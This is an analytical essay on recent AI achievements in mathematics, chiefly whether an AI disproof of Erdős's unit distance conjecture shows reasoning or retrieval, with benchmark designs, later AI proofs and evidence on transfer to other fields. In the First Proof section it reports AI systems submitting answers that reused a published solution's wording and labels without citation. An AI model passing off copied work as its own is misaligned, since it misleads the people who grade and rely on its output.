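| What people could do without AI | Nothing, although mathematicians had eighty years to try |

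Outsiders don't need all this material to find evidence against reasoning, and the claim that they do is the argument's weakest step. Bloom refuted OpenAI's claim about GPT-5 and ten open Erdős problems without seeing any training data, because the solutions were already in the literature. An earlier document containing the unit distance proof would likewise refute the claim that the proof was original.

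Other evidence is also available without full disclosure. Anthropic's model produced different proofs, which makes it less likely that OpenAI's success came from a leaked private draft. A correct proof of this length is also enough to rule out blind search through possible texts.

Mossel's argument is stronger when the possible source is private or obscure. Bloom could search the published literature, but nobody outside OpenAI can search its training data for an unpublished remark about fields of growing degree, and rerunning the model doesn't rule one out. Mossel's argument shows that outsiders can't exclude this kind of retrieval, but it doesn't show that the claim of reasoning is untestable.

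He also treats the proof as either reasoning or plagiarism, depending on whether anyone can point to a near-duplicate in the training data. But a proof with no near-duplicate could still come from trial and error, so the transcript and the failed attempts would matter even if the training data were public.

### First Proof

The First Proof project gives AI systems research questions whose answers have never appeared online. For *First Proof* (2026), mathematicians took ten questions from their own unpublished work and posted the answers in encrypted form, so models could not copy them. Anyone could try the questions before the mathematicians released the answers on 13 February. In *First Proof submissions*, OpenAI said that at least five of its model's ten attempts had a high chance of being correct. But The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* describes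 those attempts as a "chaotic sprint" with human prompting that broke the rules, which encrypting the answers could not prevent.

For the next batch, the organisers ran every system themselves. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe the procedure:

- Mathematicians contributed problems with unpublished proofs of at most eight pages. They agreed not to discuss the problems with any AI system except under an arrangement that prevented the provider from keeping the data.
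- The organisers tried the problems on several leading models. They discarded one problem because a model immediately reduced it to a published result, and another because a model found a reference from which the answer quickly followed.
- Four systems then had 24 hours to answer ten problems, with no human interaction.
- Thirty experts graded the answers without knowing which system had written them. At least two experts read each one.

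At least one system received a passing grade on seven of the ten problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI and formal mathematics, notes that this total combines the successes of four systems. The best single system got six or seven right, as Howlett reported in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (2026).

This design rules out selective reporting, human help and retrieval of the finished answer as explanations for a success, but it can't rule out retrieval of a closely related proof. One contributor had already published a solution to a problem similar to the one he supplied. Three systems solved the new problem by adapting that solution, and several of the answers reused its wording and even its labels without citing it. Abouzaid and colleagues write that a human who submitted such an answer would have been flagged for plagiarism.

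On three other problems, systems found arguments that differed from the human ones, including a new approach to a problem about random processes that impressed the referees. No system made substantial progress on a geometry problem from Larry Guth. *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of the results, reports that Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, thought the unsolved problems were further from the published literature, not necessarily harder. That would fit both recombination of known work and reasoning, since people also find it easier to solve problems that resemble ones they know.

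The scores in the October 2026 batch were considerably higher. ProofCouncil, a harness that combines models from several companies, solved nine of the ten problems, and GPT-6 Astra solved seven by itself, according to First Proof (2026). Each problem was solved by at least one system. GPT-6 Astra's run cost $36 and ProofCouncil's cost $1,888.

The organisers also began to deduct points for wrong answers, so that a system would do better to submit nothing than a bad proof. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Anthropic's entry, Siege, declined to answer five of the problems and solved three of the other five. Wood found this kind of information missing in the unit distance case. GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models available, failed to solve three in ten problems.

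Ten problems are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. With seven successes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 93%. The contributors also chose problems with proofs of at most 12 pages, so the results don't show how the systems would do on problems that need much longer proofs.

### Open problems and old training cutoffs

First Proof's organisers have to trust that nobody leaked the answers, a risk that open problems avoid because they have no known answers. But a new solution is difficult to check, so many benchmarks ask for an object that a computer can test. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) introduces one such benchmark, HorizonMath. This approach works only for certain problems, and the requested object may not exist. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, Epoch AI estimates that 10% to 40% of the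 problems in its own benchmark of this type have no solution of the required form.

FrontierMath Erdős avoids both difficulties by accepting a Lean proof of either the conjecture or its negation. Because its problems are well studied, a complete solution is also unlikely to have gone unnoticed in a journal. A success is therefore strong evidence that the model did not retrieve a whole proof, though it could still have found the proof by combining published results.

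Once someone solves a problem, later models may learn the solution in training. The problem is still a fair test for models whose training ended before the solution appeared. People and AI systems have solved 17 of the problems in Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark since its launch, but the latest training cutoff among the tested models is June 2026, before any of those solutions existed.

The same reasoning applies to Google's offline rerun of the unit distance problem. *Stellar Colosseum*, which reports the rerun, doesn't give a training cutoff for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but First Proof's organisers were already using that model between 23 and 30 April 2026, several weeks before OpenAI's announcement. The April version therefore can't have learned OpenAI's proof in training. Google could have updated the model under the same name, a practice Mossel warns about, but it now looks unlikely that the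 proof leaked through training data.

GPT-5.5 Pro succeeded in seven of eight trials on the sum-product conjecture, which is similar evidence. Mathematicians consulted that model while working on their own disproof, so it existed before they published. The model must therefore have worked without the finished proof, unless OpenAI later updated it or it found the answer through a web search.

### Searching the training data

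A model with public training data would allow a more direct test. If it produced a new proof, anyone could search the data for earlier versions of the argument, its main idea, and papers that combined some of its parts. Mossel names IBM's Granite models as an exception to the usual secrecy because IBM has released their training data, training procedure and weights. The training data of OLMo 2, the model Cooper and colleagues used to measure memorisation, are also public.

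Nobody appears to have reported a discovery like the unit distance proof from a model of this kind. Even Kimi K3, an open-weight model whose parameters anyone can download, made major errors in every submission to First Proof's October test. Researchers could use the weights to study the model's internals, but the weights alone wouldn't show what text it was trained on.

OpenAI could narrow the gap without publishing its data if it let outside number theorists choose what to search for and reported every result. They could look for any passage that connects unit distances with class field towers, or suggests raising the degree of a number field while keeping the primes fixed. Finding one dated before May 2026 would greatly strengthen the case that the model retrieved the main idea. An unpublished source would be less likely if they found nothing, but the search could still miss a hint in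 different words or another language.

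## Whether the result carries over to the rest of mathematics

Even if the model reasoned its way to the unit distance disproof, it might have been good at only one kind of problem. That was a reasonable suspicion in May 2026. The result was a counterexample rather than a proof, it extended an eighty-year-old construction, and persistence and wide knowledge of the literature, both strengths of language models, helped in finding it.

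### The case for a narrow reading

When Timothy Gowers first heard about the result, on a Zoom call with Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, he mistakenly thought the model had proved Erdős's conjecture. He writes in the companion paper by Alon and colleagues that he spent the evening adjusting his world view, because if AI could find such a proof, it might soon be all over for mathematicians. The next morning he learned that it was a disproof, "which came as a big relief".

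Gowers expected a proof to need a major new idea, since the tools Guth and Katz used on the related distinct distances problem hadn't settled this one. He could imagine a computer finding a counterexample "by trying lots of things and at some point getting lucky", though he added that he wasn't saying this had happened.

Proving the conjecture means dealing with every possible arrangement of n points, including arrangements nobody has thought of, whereas refuting it takes only one family of arrangements, however many others failed first. But this counterexample is an infinite family of enormous sets, so a computer can't check it by counting, and showing that the sets work took general lemmas about lattices and number fields. The disproof therefore already contained some positive theorems, although they were fairly short and relied on existing theory.

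Thomas Bloom's surprise faded slightly when he learned that the result was a counterexample, and a little more when he saw that it generalised Erdős's grid. He asked whether it had taught mathematicians anything new about the problem and answered "a moderated yes", because it showed that number theory has more to offer discrete geometry than people had suspected. But it supplied none of the new geometric tools or structural results he would expect from a proof of the conjecture.

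Daniel Litt wondered how many well-known problems have short, clever answers that everyone has missed. He thinks such problems are unusual in his own field, algebraic and arithmetic geometry, because famous problems there tend to need new theory and many people work on long programmes instead of single problems. AI had made little difference to that field by May, but he didn't expect this to last.

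None of the three predicted that AI would stay limited, but their reasons for caution suggest where it might have failed to progress. If Gowers's relief was justified, AI would still fail at theorems that need a major new idea. Bloom's reservations suggest that it would find examples without producing tools that other people could use. If Litt's class of problems is small, the successes would end once AI had worked through it.

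Gowers himself thought a plateau was unlikely. He expected AI to soon solve many problems that people would "find hard to explain away as easier than expected with hindsight".

The construction itself has limited reach. In the companion paper, Will Sawin explains why it is hard to apply to the question of how few different distances n points can have. For unit distances, each useful pair of prime ideals doubles the number of choices. For different distances, a prime ideal of norm p improves the count only by a factor of 1 + 1/p. Ignoring constants, the primes up to 10,000 would gain a factor of about 9 for each unit of degree, but the fields that supply them would lose a factor of about e^33. Sawin finds a similar obstacle for unit distances in three dimensions. The technique therefore probably doesn't extend to these two problems, though a related idea did work for the sum-product conjecture.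 Whether AI can do other kinds of mathematics with other techniques remains open.

### The record since May

The best-known results of July 2026 were mostly disproofs too. The Algorithmic Bridge mentions the 30-year-old Dinitz-Garg-Goemans conjecture and the 153-year-old Maxwell conjecture. According to Bespoke Labs' *ConjectureBench*, a mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 also found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939.

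But Bespoke Labs also reports that GPT-5.6 proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which dates from the 1970s. The conjecture states that in any network that stays connected when any one link is removed, one can choose closed loops that together use every link exactly twice. A lucky example could not have proved this, because the conjecture covers every such network.

In August, OpenAI published ten results on problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. Williams (2026) recounts in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that in September the company solved the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. OpenAI released 372 more results on 6 October. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already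 In Shock* (2026), the company said that a single agent had produced almost all of them from a single prompt.

Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and claimed special cases of another 27%. They count 78 of the results, or 21%, as counterexamples. A rough keyword search of the abstracts in 机器之心's *翻完OpenAI的722篇数学手稿，我们挑出了最重的30道名题* (2026) found only about 50 that mentioned a disproof or counterexample. By either count, most of the results are not counterexamples.

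*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the broadest count. It ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and finds that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record for a single year was four. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results over the past decade. djbinder concludes that the data don't support the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples.

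The ranking measures attention, not difficulty. Papers often mention the Riemann hypothesis because their theorems assume it, while a difficult question that nobody has named rarely appears in such a list. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) describes counting solutions to problems on existing lists as a crude metric for much the same reason. The AI wave that djbinder describes also includes problems that people solved with heavy AI assistance, so the 32 doesn't measure what machines can do alone.

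The share of counterexamples is also easy to misread, because it depends on how many of the conjectures were false. Suppose that 90 of 100 conjectures are true and 10 are false, and that a system can prove a fifth of the true ones and refute half of the false ones. It would produce 18 proofs and 5 counterexamples, so counterexamples would be only 22% of its results, even though it was two and a half times as likely to succeed on a false conjecture as on a true one. Comparing AI with people helps, since most famous conjectures are probably true whoever attempts them, but the two haven't attempted exactly the same problems. The count is therefore good evidence that AI isn't confined to counterexamples, but weaker evidence that it finds proofs just as easily.

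### Zeros of the zeta function

The zeros of the Riemann zeta function, the inputs at which it equals zero, determine how the prime numbers are distributed. The zeros that matter are complex numbers with a real part between 0 and 1. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that they all have a real part of 1/2, which would put them on one vertical line. By the summer of 2026, mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them are on the line. In August, an unreleased version of Claude raised this lower bound to 67.2%, as described in Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026).

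Jarred Sumner, who gave the instructions, isn't a mathematician, and his messages to Claude were mostly variants of "keep going" and "believe in yourself". He asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself. Two of these developed the key ideas, 13 contributed to them, and 30 looked for new ideas but found none. The rest checked the arguments or helped to write the paper.

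Those messages contained no mathematics, but Anthropic thinks they helped Claude overcome its initial scepticism, and it was Sumner who decided to continue after 650 failures.

The result combines earlier work. In 1973 Hugh Montgomery introduced methods for studying the zeros, but they relied on the Riemann hypothesis. Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh later removed this assumption, and Claude combined their results with Bombieri's 2000 paper. That paper used a quadratic form, an expression such as x² − y² in which every term has degree 2. Zeros on the line correspond to directions in which the form is positive, and zeros off the line to directions in which it is negative. Claude then estimated the number of directions from two totals that number theorists know how to calculate.

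A much simpler inequality of the same kind illustrates the idea. If some numbers have a positive sum S and their squares add up to Q, then at least S²/Q of the numbers are positive. So if 100 numbers add up to 80 and their squares add up to 100, at least 64 of them are positive, whatever the individual numbers are. Anthropic identifies the new step as the "courage" to treat the positive and negative directions together instead of separating them first.

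James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea" and that the result seemed to provide one. He also said that these approaches offered no route to the Riemann hypothesis itself. Even a proof that 100% of the zeros are on the critical line wouldn't be enough, because infinitely many zeros could still lie off the line and make up 0% of the total.

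### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In the 3-SAT problem, you are given n true-or-false variables and a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables, and must decide whether some choice of values satisfies every condition. Trying all the choices takes about 2^n steps. Researchers had found faster algorithms, but these still took about c^n steps for some fixed c above 1. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that no algorithm could do fundamentally better. Theorists had used it for years to argue that many other problems are hard.

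OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation on 26 October 2026, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*. Anthropic posted its own in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. The "2^o(n)" means that the exponent in the running time grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. According to Anthropic, an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input.

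This result is also a disproof, but it required a positive theorem about infinitely many cases. Refuting the claim that no fast algorithm exists meant finding one and proving that it works on every possible list of conditions. A system that looked only for unusual exceptions wouldn't have found this algorithm, so sorting results into proofs and disproofs can hide what kind of work they took.

It is harder to say whether the refutation needed a new idea. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the refutation came with a machine-checked Lean proof and that researchers had posted simpler proofs within days. Experts could evidently absorb the argument quickly, which suggests that it didn't depend on much unfamiliar theory. Their speed isn't evidence that they would soon have found the argument themselves, since the unit distance disproof was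 also much easier to simplify than to discover.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Three weeks before the Exponential Time Hypothesis was disproved, OpenAI's October release included a proof of a partial version of the Riemann hypothesis. The 199-page proof shows that no nontrivial zero of the zeta function has a real part above 7/8 or, by symmetry, below 1/8. Mathematicians had previously excluded zeros only from a thin region at each edge of the critical strip, and that region narrowed towards nothing higher up. The new theorem limits how far the number of primes below x can be from the standard estimate. For x = 10^24, the error is at most roughly 10^21, while the full hypothesis would limit it to roughly 10^12.

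This "quasi-Riemann hypothesis" is the clearest test of Gowers's worry because it is a hard positive theorem whose proof number theorists have studied. They had long expected a proof to need new concepts, but Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech, whose techniques this one uses, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who said nobody had imagined proving something so strong without also proving the full hypothesis. OpenAI said this result didn't come from its standard procedure, so the claim about one agent and one prompt may not apply to it.

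On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full hypothesis, written in 17 million lines of Lean. By the next day, independent mathematicians had run it through several proof-checking programs and found every step valid.

Alpöge wrote that he discovered the proof "working with Claude" (quoted in Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). He is a number theorist, so his contribution may have been much larger than Sumner's encouragement. The proof shows what an expert and a model can do together, but it is unclear how much the model contributed or how closely Alpöge directed it.

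In March, Terence Tao had said that mathematicians valued problems like this one partly because they were fairly sure that "a new type of mathematics has to be created", or at least a new connection between distant areas. Williams reports that the proof is still too long, broad and rough for anyone to tell whether it contains either. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, but it reached more than 250,000 pages of what he called an "unreadable travesty of slop".

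The proof's length doesn't show whether it contains new concepts, because a Lean proof may have to build up a lot of background that a paper would cite, as happened with the unit distance disproof. The problem's fame doesn't show this either, since experts had expected new concepts in the quasi-Riemann proof and found none. Mathematicians are also checking a 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. If it holds up, comparing the two proofs could help show which ideas the problem required.

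### What one disproof could show

In May, nobody could have inferred from the unit distance disproof that AI could prove hard positive theorems, because a system that was good only at extending known constructions could have produced the same three pages. Gowers's relief was therefore reasonable on the evidence he had. The proofs of the cycle double cover conjecture and the quasi-Riemann hypothesis now show, independently of the May result, that AI can prove such theorems. Later models produced these proofs, so they don't show whether the model that disproved Erdős's conjecture could have proved anything comparable.

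Gowers's forecast has held up better than his relief. Within six months AI had solved many problems that are hard to dismiss as easier than they looked. Other well-informed people expected slower progress. Williams notes that Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and that a group of superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, gave AI only a 10% chance of solving another Millennium problem by the end of the year.

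The quasi-Riemann proof also weakens the assumption, which was behind the relief, that a famous positive theorem would need a major new idea. The proof apparently took a great deal of work to fit existing ideas together, much as the unit distance disproof did on a smaller scale. AI may therefore have moved from counterexamples to proofs without yet showing that it can invent new concepts.

The answer to Litt's question is more mixed. AI has now produced a 199-page argument, which goes beyond the short, clever kind he had in mind. But Leech and colleagues report that the October results took an average of about three hours each of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing time. Evidently, a system that knew enough mathematics could solve quite a lot of well-known problems fairly easily.

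The mathematician Roman Sauer gives one example in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). He had a favourite trick of replacing a manifold, a kind of higher-dimensional surface, with an object from a different branch of mathematics. OpenAI's model used the trick, along with two papers that had applied it, to solve two problems that "could not be farther apart". Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative", which seems fair by the usual standards of mathematics, even though he could recognise where the main tool came from.

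Bloom had wanted tools that others could use, and there are some signs of these too. Four other papers in OpenAI's release cite the quasi-Riemann proof. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University told Quanta Magazine that most consequences of the Riemann hypothesis already follow from the weaker theorem.

### Theories, questions and explanations

Nearly all this evidence comes from problems that people had already stated. Much of mathematics happens earlier, when someone chooses the definitions. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), the mathematician David Bessis gives an example from his own work. The theorem he considers his second best takes only a few pages to prove "once you get the preliminaries right", and each preliminary is easier still, but the hard part was finding them. A list of open problems can't test this skill, because a problem gets onto the list only after somebody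 has supplied the concepts needed to state it.

Gowers guessed in May that AI would soon reach a high level at building theories, formulating definitions and asking interesting questions. His other forecast gives some reason to take this one seriously, but there have been far fewer chances to check it. A student event at Caltech might have been a small test. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the organisers planned for teams to use AI to solve conjectures and "build new mathematical theories", but changed the aim to finding new proofs of old results after thousands of people signed a protest letter.

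There is slightly more evidence on whether AI can choose questions. Claude was given the Riemann hypothesis to work on and ended up with a theorem about the share of zeros on the critical line. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American that this was further evidence of AI doing interesting research "as opposed to just solving specific problems that are fed into it". But mathematicians had been raising the proven share for decades, so Claude turned to an established question rather than inventing one.

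Erdős often stated his questions ambiguously, and Quanta Magazine describes how Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each before putting it on his site. So when a model solves one of these problems, Bloom has already done part of the work of asking a good question.

The record is also weak on explaining proofs. Human experts turned the unit distance disproof into a few readable pages within weeks, and others have made progress with the quasi-Riemann proof, but an attempt to make the proof of the Riemann hypothesis readable has so far failed. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, expects that mathematicians could do "all sorts of new things" with the ideas in OpenAI's October papers if they understood them. He hopes that people will keep working to understand such ideas, but he recognises that they could also hand that work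 to the models.

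## Whether it shows ability outside mathematics

OpenAI's announcement went from one theorem to most of science in a couple of paragraphs. The inference has roughly these steps:

1. To disprove the conjecture, the model kept a complicated argument coherent, connected distant areas of knowledge and produced work that survived expert scrutiny.
2. These abilities are general, so a model that has them in mathematics also has them elsewhere.
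3. Research in biology, physics, materials science, engineering, medicine and AI needs the same abilities.
4. So the result is a reason to expect useful research from AI in those fields.

The inference depends on the second step, which OpenAI never states. OpenAI stated the conclusion fairly modestly, writing that people would still choose the problems. But it also predicted that AI was about to take "a very serious role in the creative parts of research", most importantly in AI research.

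The first step is mostly right, since experts found no gap in the final answer. The model was less reliable while working toward that answer, and repeatedly made the same pigeonhole mistake. According to Understanding AI's reading of OpenAI's chart, the model solved the problem only about half the time, even with the largest compute budget.

The fields the model connected are also more alike than they sound. Discrete geometry and class field theory both consist of definitions and theorems. The model could therefore check by calculation whether a link between them worked, whereas no calculation can settle whether a treatment that works in mice will work in people.

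This difference also matters for the third step. In mathematics, a valid argument from true premises is a proof and needs no experiment, but a medical argument can be just as coherent and still be wrong because one of its premises about the body is false. A success rate of one half is also much more useful when answers are easy to check. If a model writes 20 proofs and 10 are correct, experts can find the good ones by reading them, whereas finding the 10 drugs that work among 20 proposed would take 20 trials.

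The model's breadth of knowledge probably extends to other fields, because language models learn from texts on biology and engineering as well as mathematics. Its persistence is less useful in those fields, because a failed experiment in materials science, for example, may take weeks in a laboratory, while a failed proof takes some computing time.

### What "general-purpose" leaves open

OpenAI describes the model as general-purpose, which rules out a specialised theorem prover. But a general-purpose model could still have had a great deal of mathematical training, and the announcement doesn't give what share of the training was mathematical.

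Companies have good reason to include a lot of mathematics in training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and training strengthens whatever led to a good score, so the method is easiest to use when a program can do the scoring. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It notes that AI companies have explicitly targeted these areas and that progress may not have sped up where answers are harder to check. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a benchmark where models work without external tools, but it had too little data from before reasoning models to be confident.

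A general model, meaning one that will attempt any task, can therefore still be much better at the tasks it has practised most. So the second step of OpenAI's inference depends on whether practising mathematics also makes a model better at other tasks.

### Training a model only on mathematics

Researchers can test this directly on small models. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, first compared more than 20 open models that had received extra training in reasoning. They measured transfer with an index:

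transfer = 100 × (average relative gain on other tasks) / (average relative gain on mathematics).

Most models that did well in mathematics failed to carry their gains over to other domains. Regardless of size, models trained with reinforcement learning consistently did better on an index of relative gains than those trained to imitate worked solutions. On this index, a rise from 10% to 15% on a benchmark counts as a 50% gain.

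These models differed in many other ways, so Huan and colleagues then ran a controlled experiment. They took one model with 14 billion parameters, Qwen3-14B-Base, and trained it on the same mathematics problems by two methods. One version learned to imitate solutions written by a larger model. The other wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was correct. Each score below is an average over four benchmarks, in per cent:

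| Type of task | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning (science, code, planning, medicine) | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks needing little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(Huan and colleagues print 60.0 where the table has 51.0, but the four scores they list average 51.0.)

Imitation and reinforcement learning gave similar results in mathematics but very different ones elsewhere. After imitation, the model's score for answering questions in a conversation fell from 10.0% to 1.7%, and its score for following instructions fell from 69.2% to 42.3%. After reinforcement learning, both scores rose. Huan and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning changed the model's internal representations less than imitation did. In the model's mathematical writing, reinforcement learning mostly changed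 the use of logical words such as "But" and "So", whereas imitation also changed the use of many words unrelated to the task.

Companies rely heavily on reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, so the more favourable result is probably the more relevant one. It gives the second step some support, because a model that practised only mathematics also improved at science questions (from 42.6% to 57.7%) and coding (from 29.7% to 40.6%).

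But about two-thirds of the improvement in other reasoning came from a single planning benchmark, where the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. The imitating model improved even more, to 68.6%. A jump this large from such a low start may be partly due to the model learning to give its answers in the expected form. By the index, about 80% of the relative gain in mathematics carried over to other reasoning after reinforcement learning. Excluding the planning benchmark lowers this to about 15%. The score in medicine, one of the fields OpenAI mentioned, rose by only 2.6 points.

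All these tests use short questions with known answers, and the model is tiny by the standards of late 2026. The experiment shows that some transfer is possible, but not how much an ability to disprove conjectures would help in a biology laboratory.

### Looking for a common factor

Another way to look for a general skill is to compare many models on different kinds of benchmarks. If one number per model predicted its scores in mathematics, coding and conversation, this would suggest a common factor like the one psychologists have found in human test scores. Epoch AI's capabilities index, for example, combines many benchmarks into one score per model.

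But scores can rise together without a shared skill causing it. Children with larger feet tend to know more words, because older children have both larger feet and larger vocabularies. Newer AI models usually have more computing power and more training of every kind than older ones, so their scores in mathematics and biology could rise together even if practice at one did nothing for the other. A fair comparison would need models of similar age and size with different mathematical training, which is closer to what Huan and colleagues did.

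Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (2026) that a benchmark can usually show which of two models is better, but not how much better, because a small increase in score could reflect a large increase in ability or almost none. So even with a strong common factor, we couldn't tell how much improvement in another field a given improvement in mathematics corresponds to.

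### Software tasks

In AI research, the field OpenAI emphasised most, there is now direct evidence. METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures models by their time horizon. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its researchers first estimate how long a human expert needs for each task. They then fit a logistic curve that predicts a model's chance of success from this time. In a simple form, the curve is

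p(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon, and b measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t = h, the model has a 50% chance of success. If b is 1, the chance is 80% for tasks a quarter as long as h.

The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

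The trend is more certain than the number of hours. METR estimates how long a task takes by averaging the times of people who succeeded at it. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in these times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours. Including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people.

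### Research tasks at OpenAI

METR's tasks are self-contained, and everyday research often isn't. OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates how often the company's coding agents completed real research tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October the agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%.

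Success depended much more on the kind of task than on its length. From August to mid-October, the agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Both are technical jobs at the same company, so AI's ability varies within technical work, not just between formal subjects and everything else.

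Fitting METR's curve to the October figures, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical lengths for the two groups of tasks, gives a horizon of about 2.2 hours and a b of about 0.66. Success falls off so gradually that tasks would have to be only about a quarter of an hour long for an 80% chance of success. This is a rough extrapolation from two numbers, but the technology writer Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gets a similar result, with comparisons that imply about 12 minutes for OpenAI's agents at 80% success. He calculates that horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those OpenAI found internally for the same models, and 41 times as long as Google's.

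Naam concludes that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do in practice, partly because people choose benchmark tasks that a program can grade. The gap is large, but the two kinds of measurement have different biases. OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to give the agents. They may avoid hopeless tasks, which would raise the success rate, or assign vague ones that no person could finish without asking questions, which would lower it. OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed what they delegate between March and October, so the doubling doesn't measure improvement in the agents alone.

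The agents are valuable to researchers despite this unreliability. When a survey asked what they would give up to keep the agents, the median OpenAI researcher chose 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. But little of the agents' work resembles the creative research that OpenAI predicted in May. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports from the company's earlier data that agents mostly wrote code, ran evaluations, fixed infrastructure and monitored experiments. High-level planning was a small part of their work, and people had to intervene at least once in more than half of their successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Researchers may prefer to do the planning themselves, so these figures don't show that the agents can't do it.

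METR's study of Anthropic, published in early November, concluded that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at the company, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). That would strongly support OpenAI's prediction about AI research, but the published study is heavily redacted, and Naam complains that Anthropic had METR remove the most compelling evidence.

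### Work that is hard to score

METR also tried tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, which METR's researchers scored. According to Newsroom America's retelling of a report by MIT Technology Review, the researchers considered none of the evaluations useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor said he wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

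The philosophical task comes unusually close to testing the second step of OpenAI's inference, because it tests whether a model can judge a complicated argument when no calculation or proof checker can show whether the argument is good. If keeping a mathematical argument coherent used a fully general skill, we would expect models that are strong at mathematics to do well here too. But METR tested public models, not the one that disproved the conjecture, and judging an argument isn't quite the same as constructing one. Philosophers also disagree about which arguments are good, so a low score might sometimes reflect an unusual opinion rather than poor judgment.

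Designing an evaluation is closer to choosing a research question than to answering one. The designer has to decide what is worth measuring and foresee how a model might score well without having the ability being measured. OpenAI's prompt gave the model a precise conjecture, so the unit distance result can't show whether it can do either.

People often illustrate uneven ability with failures on much easier tasks. In a comment on Understanding AI's article, a reader pointed out that GPT-5.5 could disprove the conjecture with a hint but couldn't solve a visual puzzle from the ARC collection that the reader guaranteed anyone could do. This is an anecdote about one puzzle, and newer models have overtaken GPT-5.5. METR's results are better evidence because its staff scored the work and used recent models, although neither of its tasks is easy for people.

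METR also found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, so the failures don't show that systems trained mainly on checkable problems can never learn judgement.

### A general skill or a peak

The disproof could be a sign of a general skill that will soon appear in other fields. Training on mathematics alone improved performance on science questions and code, which supports this reading, as does the progress on work that is hard to score. The disproof could also reflect uneven ability that is strongest where companies trained hardest and where wrong answers were easy to reject. The difference between 79% and 25% within one company's research supports this second reading, as do the evaluations that nobody at METR found useful.

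The evidence suggests that models have some abilities that carry over between fields, but that their performance still depends heavily on the task, including how much they have practised that kind of work and how easily they can detect their own mistakes. A single theorem can't show how much each of these factors contributed.

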